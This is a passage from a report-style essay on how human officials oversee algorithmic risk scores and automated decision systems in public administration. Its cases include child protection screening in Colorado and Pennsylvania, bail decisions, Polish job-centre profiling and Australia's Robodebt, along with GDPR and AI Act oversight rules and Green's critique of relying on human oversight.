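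Now suppose the caseworker had already read the family's history, which the score mostly summarises. Among families with similar histories, a high score might be only 1.2 times as common for children who later come to harm as for those who don't. The odds rise to 1.2 to 4 and the chance to 23%, so the caseworker should not investigate. Tripling the odds would count the facts in the history twice.

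Staff could easily make this mistake with the scores that Colorado counties use. The software uses mainly records of the family's earlier contact with child protection to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Grimon and Mills (2025) evaluated one such tool in *Better Together* and noted that staff could look up nearly all of these records themselves. Staff also had important information that the software did not use, because it left out the new report.

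A score can still be useful if staff lack the time to read the records properly. Before Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its tool in 2016, hotline staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and left one in four of the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. These figures come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the tool and says staff had no efficient way to read all the available records. However, the risk levels appear to be the algorithm's own, so the figures are better evidence that staff decisions differed from its scores than that staff were wrong.

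### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Researchers rarely get to hear officials discuss a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county introduced its score in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Only randomly chosen teams could see the score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Only some of these reports went to teams that could see the score.

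The teams always looked up the family's history first, then read the new report and discussed whether to investigate. This took 12 minutes on average, although some reports took one minute and others 40. Teams with access to the score, which ran from 1 to 20, opened it only after reaching a view and took it into account in the final decision. A score below 9 meant a child had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, while a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

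Caseworkers welcomed scores that confirmed their decision. They remarked that a low score "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's decision. This is a weakness in how the teams used the tool, because a score can match a wrong decision and make everyone more confident in it.

Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed the caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another considered such scores "useless". The team had to either investigate or close the report, and a middling score didn't clearly support either choice. The screen also displayed the percentage chance of removal for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. That number can mislead because the risk rises slowly at first and then steeply. In the similar tool that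 Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. So although a 12 is past the middle of the scale, its risk is much closer to that of a 1 than a 20.

Teams spent the most effort on scores that conflicted with their decision, mainly looking for reasons the software was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these arguments were sound. One team wanted to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker pointed out that without the family's record the score "would be a 1", because the injury did not affect it. In other cases caseworkers knew that a family already had a social worker, or that the child no longer spent nights with the parent whose past had probably raised the score.

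Other explanations were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the software did not use criminal records. Their three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials. Eiermann and colleagues did not check the teams' arguments against what later happened to the children, so it is unclear how often a plausible explanation led to a bad decision.

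Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and persuaded colleagues to investigate. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because colleagues were already handling an earlier report about the same child. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with this, and the team asked those colleagues to combine the two reports. Both teams already had a reason for doubt, and the score led them to take it more seriously.

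### What the missing association means

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate when the score was higher, and found no significant association (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Here β is the change in the log odds of an investigation for each extra point on the scale. The p-value means that if there were no association, chance would produce one at least this strong about 72% of the time.

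The estimate is based on too few reports to rule out a real association. Within the usual margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from more than 60% lower to nearly 80% higher when the score is ten points higher.

The test also measures the score's influence only indirectly. If staff had judged risk the same way as the software without ever seeing a score, higher scores would still have gone with more investigations. A lack of association therefore suggests that staff and software were responding to different things, which is unsurprising when only the staff had the new report. To find out whether the score changed decisions, researchers have to compare teams that saw it with teams that did not.

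In the county's full randomised trial, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found that caseworkers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones, as Eiermann and colleagues report. Both of the changed decisions in the transcripts also moved towards more intervention. Caseworkers may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, and they may also have followed the score to protect their reputations. One team feared that, "because of the score", a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report.

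The tool reduced the time per report by about 5%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. That is 36 seconds for a 12-minute report. Grimon and Mills note that the trial, which the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted, could not reliably detect effects on what later happened to the children.

The two changed decisions are consistent with the trial's small effect. They make up about 1% of the 207 reports, but many reports came without a score, so the share among scored reports must be higher. However, the transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The county has since updated the tool and its procedures. Eiermann and colleagues found no open resistance to the score, and caseworkers did not seem to see it as a threat to their profession.

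### Seeing the score before the discussion

In Douglas County, a score could change the outcome only if it led staff to overturn a decision that several colleagues had just reached together. Seeing the score first can affect which facts a team looks for and how it interprets them. This may help people who are short of time, but it also makes it harder for them to form an independent view to check the software against.

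In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team member read the new report aloud, then someone opened the score before the team deliberated. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores visible to the teams or hidden. Managers encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require it, and teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

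Grimon and Mills found that children in the group with available scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. In their notes, they wrote more about family structure and recent changes at home, which the software did not capture well. Grimon and Mills conclude that a summary of the family's history let staff focus more on the new report.

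If they are right, an output can improve decisions even when officials do not follow it more often. A researcher who counted only how often decisions matched the scores would have missed the benefit. The improvement was greatest in complex cases, including those where staff said they were unsure. Caseworkers in Douglas County had also wanted help with such cases, but a middling score that arrived after the discussion did not give them anything new to consider.

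The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated reduction in injury admissions was 32% in an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), 29% in the January 2025 version of the study and 21% in the February 2026 version. Even 21% is a large reduction for a tool that changed which families staff investigated but not how many. Grimon and Mills also disclosed in the January 2025 version that they had chosen the group of children for the hospital analysis after registering their plan, although the main results held for the full sample.

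Neither trial varied the order of work, so the difference between the two counties may have another cause. The staff Grimon and Mills studied had helped to design their tool and knew what went into it, whereas many caseworkers in Douglas County did not. A better test would be to show the same teams the score before the discussion for some reports and after it for others.

The order also affects what researchers can observe. If officials record their own view before seeing the score, researchers can see whether the score changed their minds. Without that earlier view for comparison, researchers need a control group.

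### Two more tests in child protection

Supervisors in Northampton County responded more strongly to high scores than the Douglas County teams did. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the score with the usual case records and used both to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. There were also fewer new reports of maltreatment.

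As in Douglas County, the extreme scores mattered most. Supervisors may have acted on them more often because they had to choose which cases to look at more closely. A risk ranking is well suited to that choice, but less helpful for deciding whether a particular report describes abuse.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical fault in a large county in the western United States to study the effects of showing teams a score. From December 2021, only teams that met in the morning could see the score, because the case management system could not display it in the afternoon. Using about 130,000 records, they found small effects that faded over time. For instance, when teams with the score took up a case, they were more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment.

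The study's summary reports that access to the score reduced intervention in low-risk cases, but a simple comparison within the study shows higher intervention rates for these cases when staff used the tool, so the direction of this effect is unclear. The study also lacks exact records of which teams met in the morning before the tool arrived, which weakens the comparison. But the study found small effects, which critics would not expect from an interested party such as Vaithianathan, who led the development of similar tools.

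The fading could mean that staff lost interest in the score, or that they learned from it. Caseworkers signed up for meetings to suit their own schedules, so many probably attended both morning and afternoon sessions. Anything they learned from the scores in the morning would have helped them in the afternoon too, shrinking the difference between the sessions even though the tool had worked.

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection across the United States, fits poorly with these studies. It argues that staff under time pressure accept algorithmic recommendations by default, and that their work shifts from analysing cases to verification and handling exceptions. It draws on national data from 2010 to 2023, in which agencies that adopted an algorithm did not investigate more reports but confirmed maltreatment less often.

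National data can show that fewer investigations ended in a confirmed finding, but not how staff used a score. The decline might also reflect milder cases or a change in how investigators apply the rules. The transcripts are stronger evidence that teams in Douglas County, who discussed each report at length, did not routinely defer to the score. Staff who decide alone and in less time may behave differently, and Polish job centre clerks accepted nearly every profile that software assigned.

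### Advice from software and advice from experts

One possible cause of automation bias is that people trust advice more simply because it comes from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about a case, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

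These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but they do not show that people give advice the right amount of weight. A participant could trust both equally and still trust both far too much. The experiments also measured responses to a single hypothetical case, whereas an official might come to rely on a system after it has been right a hundred times.

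Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For example, an official might accept a high risk score for someone from an ethnic minority but question the same score for someone from the majority. Members of the public in the second experiment followed advice more when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not.

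While Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing the third experiment, the childcare benefits scandal broke in the Netherlands. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and the resulting decisions discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms.

This is plausible, but the experiments cannot test it, because the second and third differed in both timing and participants. Dutch civil servants might have been less prone to selective adherence even before the scandal, because of their training or experience. Or they might have been as prejudiced as everyone else, but more careful to hide it in a survey when newspapers were full of stories about discrimination by officials. Repeating the experiment with members of the public after the scandal would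 have helped, because if the public had still favoured advice that fitted a stereotype, the scandal alone would be a poor explanation for the civil servants' answers.

Child protection agencies provide some evidence from real decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after Allegheny County introduced a scoring tool. If staff had followed high scores more readily for Black families, the tool would have tended to widen the gap. An earlier version of the study put the gap among the highest-risk reports at 10.6 percentage points before the tool and 1.8 points after it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. However, the county's software selects an investigation by default for the highest scores, so the result does not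 show how staff would have treated the same scores without a default. Two of the three researchers also helped to develop tools of this kind.

### Experience and tools that nobody uses

In interviews with frontline officials, Snow found that most combined a tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. How officials responded depended partly on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it and could suggest changes to it. These findings match what happened in Douglas County, but interviews probably understate deference, because few professionals want to say that they defer to a computer.

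Officials may also rely more on a tool if they have less experience to compare it with. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to refer a case for investigation, even when cases had similar scores and other features. Some of their independence may therefore have come from a habit of investigating more, not from better judgement. But if senior staff leave and their replacements have only worked with the score, an agency could lose people who can notice when it is wrong.

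Some officials ignore the output without considering it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a tool meant to inform sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts worked. Counties had their own customs for pre-sentencing reports on defendants, and information about the tool often did not reach judges. The state's sentencing commission had also changed the tool after years of opposition, so judges who called it unhelpful may have been right.

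A low usage rate is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because judges who have never learned what a tool offers have not weighed its accuracy. An agency that tried to persuade them that algorithms are trustworthy would not address their unfamiliarity with the tool.

### Is ignoring the tool a mistake?

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm, because nobody knows what defendants in jail would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues found a way round this in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where it is largely a matter of chance which judge hears a case:

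1. They used the outcomes of defendants whom more lenient judges had released to estimate how similar defendants in jail would have behaved.
2. For each judge, they calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk.
3. They compared how many defendants in each group would miss court or face a new arrest.

The comparison holds the share of releases constant because a judge who releases few people will see little misconduct whether or not they choose well. At the same release rate, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

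The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, the less accurate judges also overreacted by jailing more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

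An agency cannot identify its best decision-makers from how often they override the system. Making overrides harder for everyone would probably have improved the average decision in this city, but it would also have restricted the judges whose overrides were better than the system's recommendations.

During the first year of Allegheny County's child protection tool, a fault made the software show staff some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff's decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Staff may have noticed the errors, or they may have ignored the scores and relied on the family's records, which the correct scores summarised. They were probably not ignoring the tool altogether, because De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that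 decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessment of risk after it was introduced. Supervisors overrode the software in about a quarter of the cases it had marked for mandatory investigation.

Grimon and Mills estimated the results of letting the algorithm decide alone and of opening an investigation for every child above a certain score. Staff who used the score and their own judgement probably did better than either arrangement would have. Grimon and Mills had to rely on estimates because a trial in which the algorithm decided alone was neither legal nor practical.

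Bail judges and child protection staff differ partly because of what the software predicts. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law requires judges to consider the risk of pretrial misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. A child protection score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but staff have to decide whether a new report meets the legal threshold for an investigation. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, state law required staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score. A child with a long history might have a score of 20, but staff should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

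This also complicates comparisons between staff and software. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score in the county they studied predicted removals over the next two years, while staff's screening decisions did not. But staff were not trying to predict removals. Their decisions could also affect the outcome, because an agency is more likely to remove a child whose family it has investigated. Hospital records are a fairer standard because child protection staff do not decide who is admitted.

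A Douglas County team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past". The team may have applied the law correctly and still left a child in danger. To learn how often this happens, a county would have to track the children whose scores its staff rejected and compare them with similar children whose scores staff accepted.

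## When the right to override exists mainly on paper

An official who thinks an output is wrong still needs a realistic way to reject it. From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Polish job centres had a formal right to overrule the automated decision system that classified unemployed people. They hardly ever did, although many of their offices considered the system useless. The case matters beyond Poland because many laws allow such systems only if a person can overrule them.

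### Three profiles for the unemployed

The Polish government introduced the system as part of a reform of its employment service, which runs job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The service had too little money to help everyone who registered. The system used 24 pieces of data about each person, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which was published after the government had decided to scrap it. Eight of them, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, came from registration. A clerk collected the other 16 in an interview. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to record each answer by choosing from a list. The list of obstacles to finding work, for example, had 22 options.

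The software scored the answers and used the scores to calculate two values, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the person's profile. The table combines AlgorithmWatch's figures with details from *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, for which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) interviewed staff and jobseekers.

| Profile | Share of jobseekers | What it opened | What it closed |
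|---|---|---|---|
| I: likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Training vouchers, money to start a business | Most other programmes, unless the job centre made an exception |
| II: needs help | About two-thirds | The right to apply for the widest range of programmes | Nothing formally, but places were scarce |
| III: far from work | About 30% | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few job centres offered | All regular programmes |

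The profile also affected how much attention people received. In one job centre, clerks met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year.

Jobseekers could not easily notice a mistake. The labour ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers, because it feared that people would lie to get a better profile. One jobseeker, who did not know which profile they had been given, told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the clerk had simply started asking questions. The system had no appeal procedure, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many people complained under administrative law.

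### Accepting was easier than refusing

Clerks could accept the software's profile of a jobseeker without giving a reason, but they had to type a justification to change it. A highlighted message warned them that the system recorded all changes. The ministry could inspect these changes later. Its handbook told clerks that they could change a profile if a jobseeker's attitude did not match their answers. The ministry therefore saw overrides partly as a defence against dishonest jobseekers, and a clerk could use one to take help away.

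According to ministry figures from 2015, clerks had changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of clerks had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because a clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and 0.58% of 234 is about 1.4. Many clerks evidently knew how to change a profile but rarely did. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues note in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong.

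Interviews in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes on average, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that clerks skipped some questions. A clerk who stopped to write a justification would have had even less time for the next person.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These figures can be consistent with an acceptance rate above 99%, because they reflect the views of offices, which individual clerks may not have shared. A clerk can also consider profiling pointless without objecting to a particular profile. If a job centre has hardly any training places to offer, moving someone from profile III to profile II may change little, so the clerk has little reason to spend time on it.

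Some clerks also found the profiles convenient. One said of people in profile III, "I don't have to take care of them", and explained that this left more time for people the office could help. Clerks in that office believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. These clerks may have really preferred to accept the profile, though partly because it reduced their workload.

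### Four kinds of barrier

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) concluded that clerks' reluctance to override the software depended on policy and on how their offices worked. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) distinguishes factors of policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and the Polish case offers examples of all four. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software.

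The ministry presented the profile as advice and left the final decision to the clerk, but it also wanted job centres across the country to make decisions in the same way, and every override made decisions less uniform. The law also had few criteria for who belonged in which profile, so a clerk who wanted to justify a change had no clear rule to cite.

Clerks in the job centres were short of time and afraid of their supervisors. National rules gave them the right to override the system, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a review of human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog.

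Professional barriers concern what clerks knew and how they understood their job. EDPS reports that clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Clerks who see their job as judging what each person needs will probably question more profiles than those who see it as completing the questionnaire correctly.

The software's compulsory justification and warning made refusing a profile harder than accepting it. Because the ministry kept the scoring formula secret, clerks also could not see which answers had produced a surprising profile, so they had little basis for disputing it.

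Removing just one of these barriers might have achieved little. Training would not have helped a clerk whose manager had banned overrides, and a manager willing to allow them could not have created more time for interviews. This may also explain why practice varied so much. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's profile effectively determined the outcome in many areas, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment.

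### Changing the answers

Clerks could also influence a profile before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although jobseekers kept mentioning both. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search skills if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Other clerks kept asking questions until they found a problem on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

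Conditional answers gave clerks similar leeway. One question asked what jobseekers would do to improve their chances, and the possible answers included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. If someone would agree to this only for good pay, the clerk had to decide quickly whether to record the person as willing.

Some of this was interpretation, with clerks picking the closest option because nothing fit. It was a workaround only when a clerk picked an option to get a particular profile. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks in some places adjusted decisions to meet jobseekers' expectations. The ministry's database contained only the option the clerk had ticked, so there was no way to tell from it which motive the clerk had.

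Counts of overrides therefore miss much of what clerks do. Suppose that clerks handle 1,000 cases, formally change six profiles and steer the answers in another 60 to get a different profile. The records would show a disagreement rate of 0.6%, although clerks disagreed with the software in 6.6% of cases. The figure of 60 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for Poland.

Researchers could test whether clerks often adjust answers to get people into profile II by checking whether an unusually large number of scores lie just inside its boundaries. But clerks can aim for a boundary only if they have some idea of how the scoring works. After a court case, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, forced the ministry to release the scoring rules. Some jobseekers then learned to game the questionnaire, so they, rather than clerks, could be responsible for a cluster of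 scores from that period.

Steering a jobseeker's answers also leaves a false record, whether the clerk meant to help the jobseeker or to get rid of them, while a formal override leaves a reason that a supervisor or a court can examine. An analyst who used the database to improve the system would read that homeless people struggled with competition, and would have no way of discovering that they needed an address.

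### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows what can happen when officials no longer investigate before the agency acts. The scheme compared the income benefit claimants reported with tax office data and demanded money back where the two did not match. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data covered longer periods, often a whole year. When more precise data was not available, the scheme spread the income evenly across the fortnights in that period.

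Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. They therefore appeared to have failed to declare A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe money.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not respond, the agency could rely on the averaged figure. An objection therefore depended on whether the claimant had kept the paperwork and understood what the agency wanted.

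The agency had largely removed the investigation but kept a form of approval by officials. According to EDPS, officials were still formally responsible for reviewing debt notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop them. But many processed the notices without a proper review, because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

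A Polish clerk had at least met the jobseeker and might have information that the software lacked. An Australian official without payslips had nothing to check the average against, so more time or courage would not have been enough. The method was also unlawful, as the Australian government accepted in court in 2019, so even an official who checked the arithmetic carefully would have confirmed a debt that had no proper legal basis.

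### What the law requires

European law addresses part of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most important for public agencies, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

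Because of the word "solely", agencies could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official press a button. EU guidelines, as reported in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". But the consultation acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

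*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they all required officials to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

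On paper, the Polish system met the requirement to allow disagreement. It failed the other two because the ministry kept the formula secret and clerks had about five minutes to interview a person and complete the form. A court could still find such a case difficult to decide, because a clerk met the jobseeker and used judgement to choose most of the answers from which the system automatically calculated the result.

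The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned private credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, but a public agency whose staff accept nearly every score may also find it harder to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

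Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

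These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act may not cover systems like the Polish one. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the Polish questionnaire added up points by a fixed formula. Robodebt's averaging was simpler still. The GDPR applies whether or not a system counts as AI, as long as it processes personal data.

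*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how human overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Neither law sets a minimum time per case or expressly forbids managers from penalising staff who override often. A Polish manager who wanted few overrides could have provided the required training and still made clear that staff were expected to override rarely.

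### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green objects more fundamentally that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green starts from evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it when it is wrong. Green also finds the requirement odd in principle, because agencies often adopt an algorithm because they believe it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

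If oversight does not work, a law that requires it offers false reassurance. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

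The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because a score could tip a close case without deciding the others. But judges would have to know how much a score had influenced them, and Green cites evidence that people often do not notice such influence.

Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. EDPS uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term for such employees, "moral crumple zones", because they take the blame and protect the technology, as the front of a car absorbs the damage to protect the driver.

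Green proposes that agencies justify a system before adopting it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and, if people are to oversee it, provide experimental evidence that those people can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

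This would bring scrutiny forward to when an agency can still choose something else. But elected bodies can also approve things without reading them properly. A council with forty reports on its agenda and no technical staff would be in much the same position as a clerk with five minutes.

The Polish case supports only part of Green's argument. The formal right to override made it possible to describe the profile as advice, while the software decided almost every case. Clerks also could not correct the most serious faults, because they could move one person to another profile but could not change the formula. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The system scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents in profile III. The ministry had also adjusted the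 formula to divide jobseekers in proportions it had chosen in advance.

Outside institutions ended the system. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. This fits Green's preference for institutional control, although the process took more than four years and the court objected to the legal procedure, not the quality of the profiles.

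However, the case provides little evidence that people are incapable of oversight. Polish clerks may have been good at recognising wrong profiles, but they had little opportunity to show it. Evidence has to come from places where officials can depart from the output fairly easily, and there it is mixed. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, while the child protection staff in Colorado probably improved on theirs.

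### Time, training, authority and protection from reprisal

The reply to Green is that oversight fails because agencies neglect the conditions it needs. EDPS lists four, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The official must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS adds that staff must get enough time and training from their agencies and must not fear consequences for overriding. Wagner (2025) likewise asks what options, data and time people have, and how far they are liable for the decision.

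The evidence for this reply is weaker than the list suggests. Poland and Robodebt show that oversight can fail when several of these conditions are missing, but they don't show that it succeeds when the conditions are present. Some individual measures have better support. EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training later showed less automation bias. Green accepts that training helps but argues that it cannot eliminate the problem. Green also accepts that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the output.

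In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system that was designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such people more authority would not make their decisions fairer. The result also supports EDPS's view that an organisation's own goals can undermine oversight, as targets did in Robodebt.

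Green and EDPS disagree less than they might seem to. Like Green, EDPS warns that human oversight cannot repair a fundamentally flawed system and should not be an excuse for using one. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and discusses Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which agencies would have to justify their systems, rotate the people who supervise them and publish tests of how well oversight works. They still disagree, mainly about how much a well-supported official can add once a system has passed such a review.

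Agencies could test this directly. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they spotted them. A job centre could do the same with invented jobseekers whose profiles are clearly wrong. It could give some randomly chosen clerks more time and no warning that changes are recorded, then compare how many of the planted errors each group caught. It would also need to plant correct profiles that look surprising, because a clerk who rejects everything unusual would otherwise score well.

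## What an observed choice says about preference

Polish clerks accepted more than 99% of the profiles that software assigned, even though 80% of their job centres wanted the system changed. Economists have long studied how to infer what people want from what they do. Their methods work only if the observer knows what else each person could have done.

### Revealed preference and the choice set

According to the principle of revealed preference, someone who picks one option over others likes it at least as much as the others. If U(d) is how much a person values option d, and C is the person's choice set, then picking d from C reveals that

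U(d) ≥ U(c) for every option c in C

McFadden (1975) applied this idea to public agencies in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developing a way to infer a rule that an organisation behaves "as if" it were following. In a second article with the same main title, McFadden (1976) used this method to examine how the California Division of Highways selected freeway routes. The "as if" matters because a rule that fits the division's decisions could reflect its engineers' own views, instructions from politicians, or both.

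The inequality compares only the options in C. If an official can use either the system or a manual process and picks the system, the choice reveals a preference for it. If C contains only the system, the choice is "silent about preferences" (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020), because the inequality compares the system with itself and holds whatever the official prefers.

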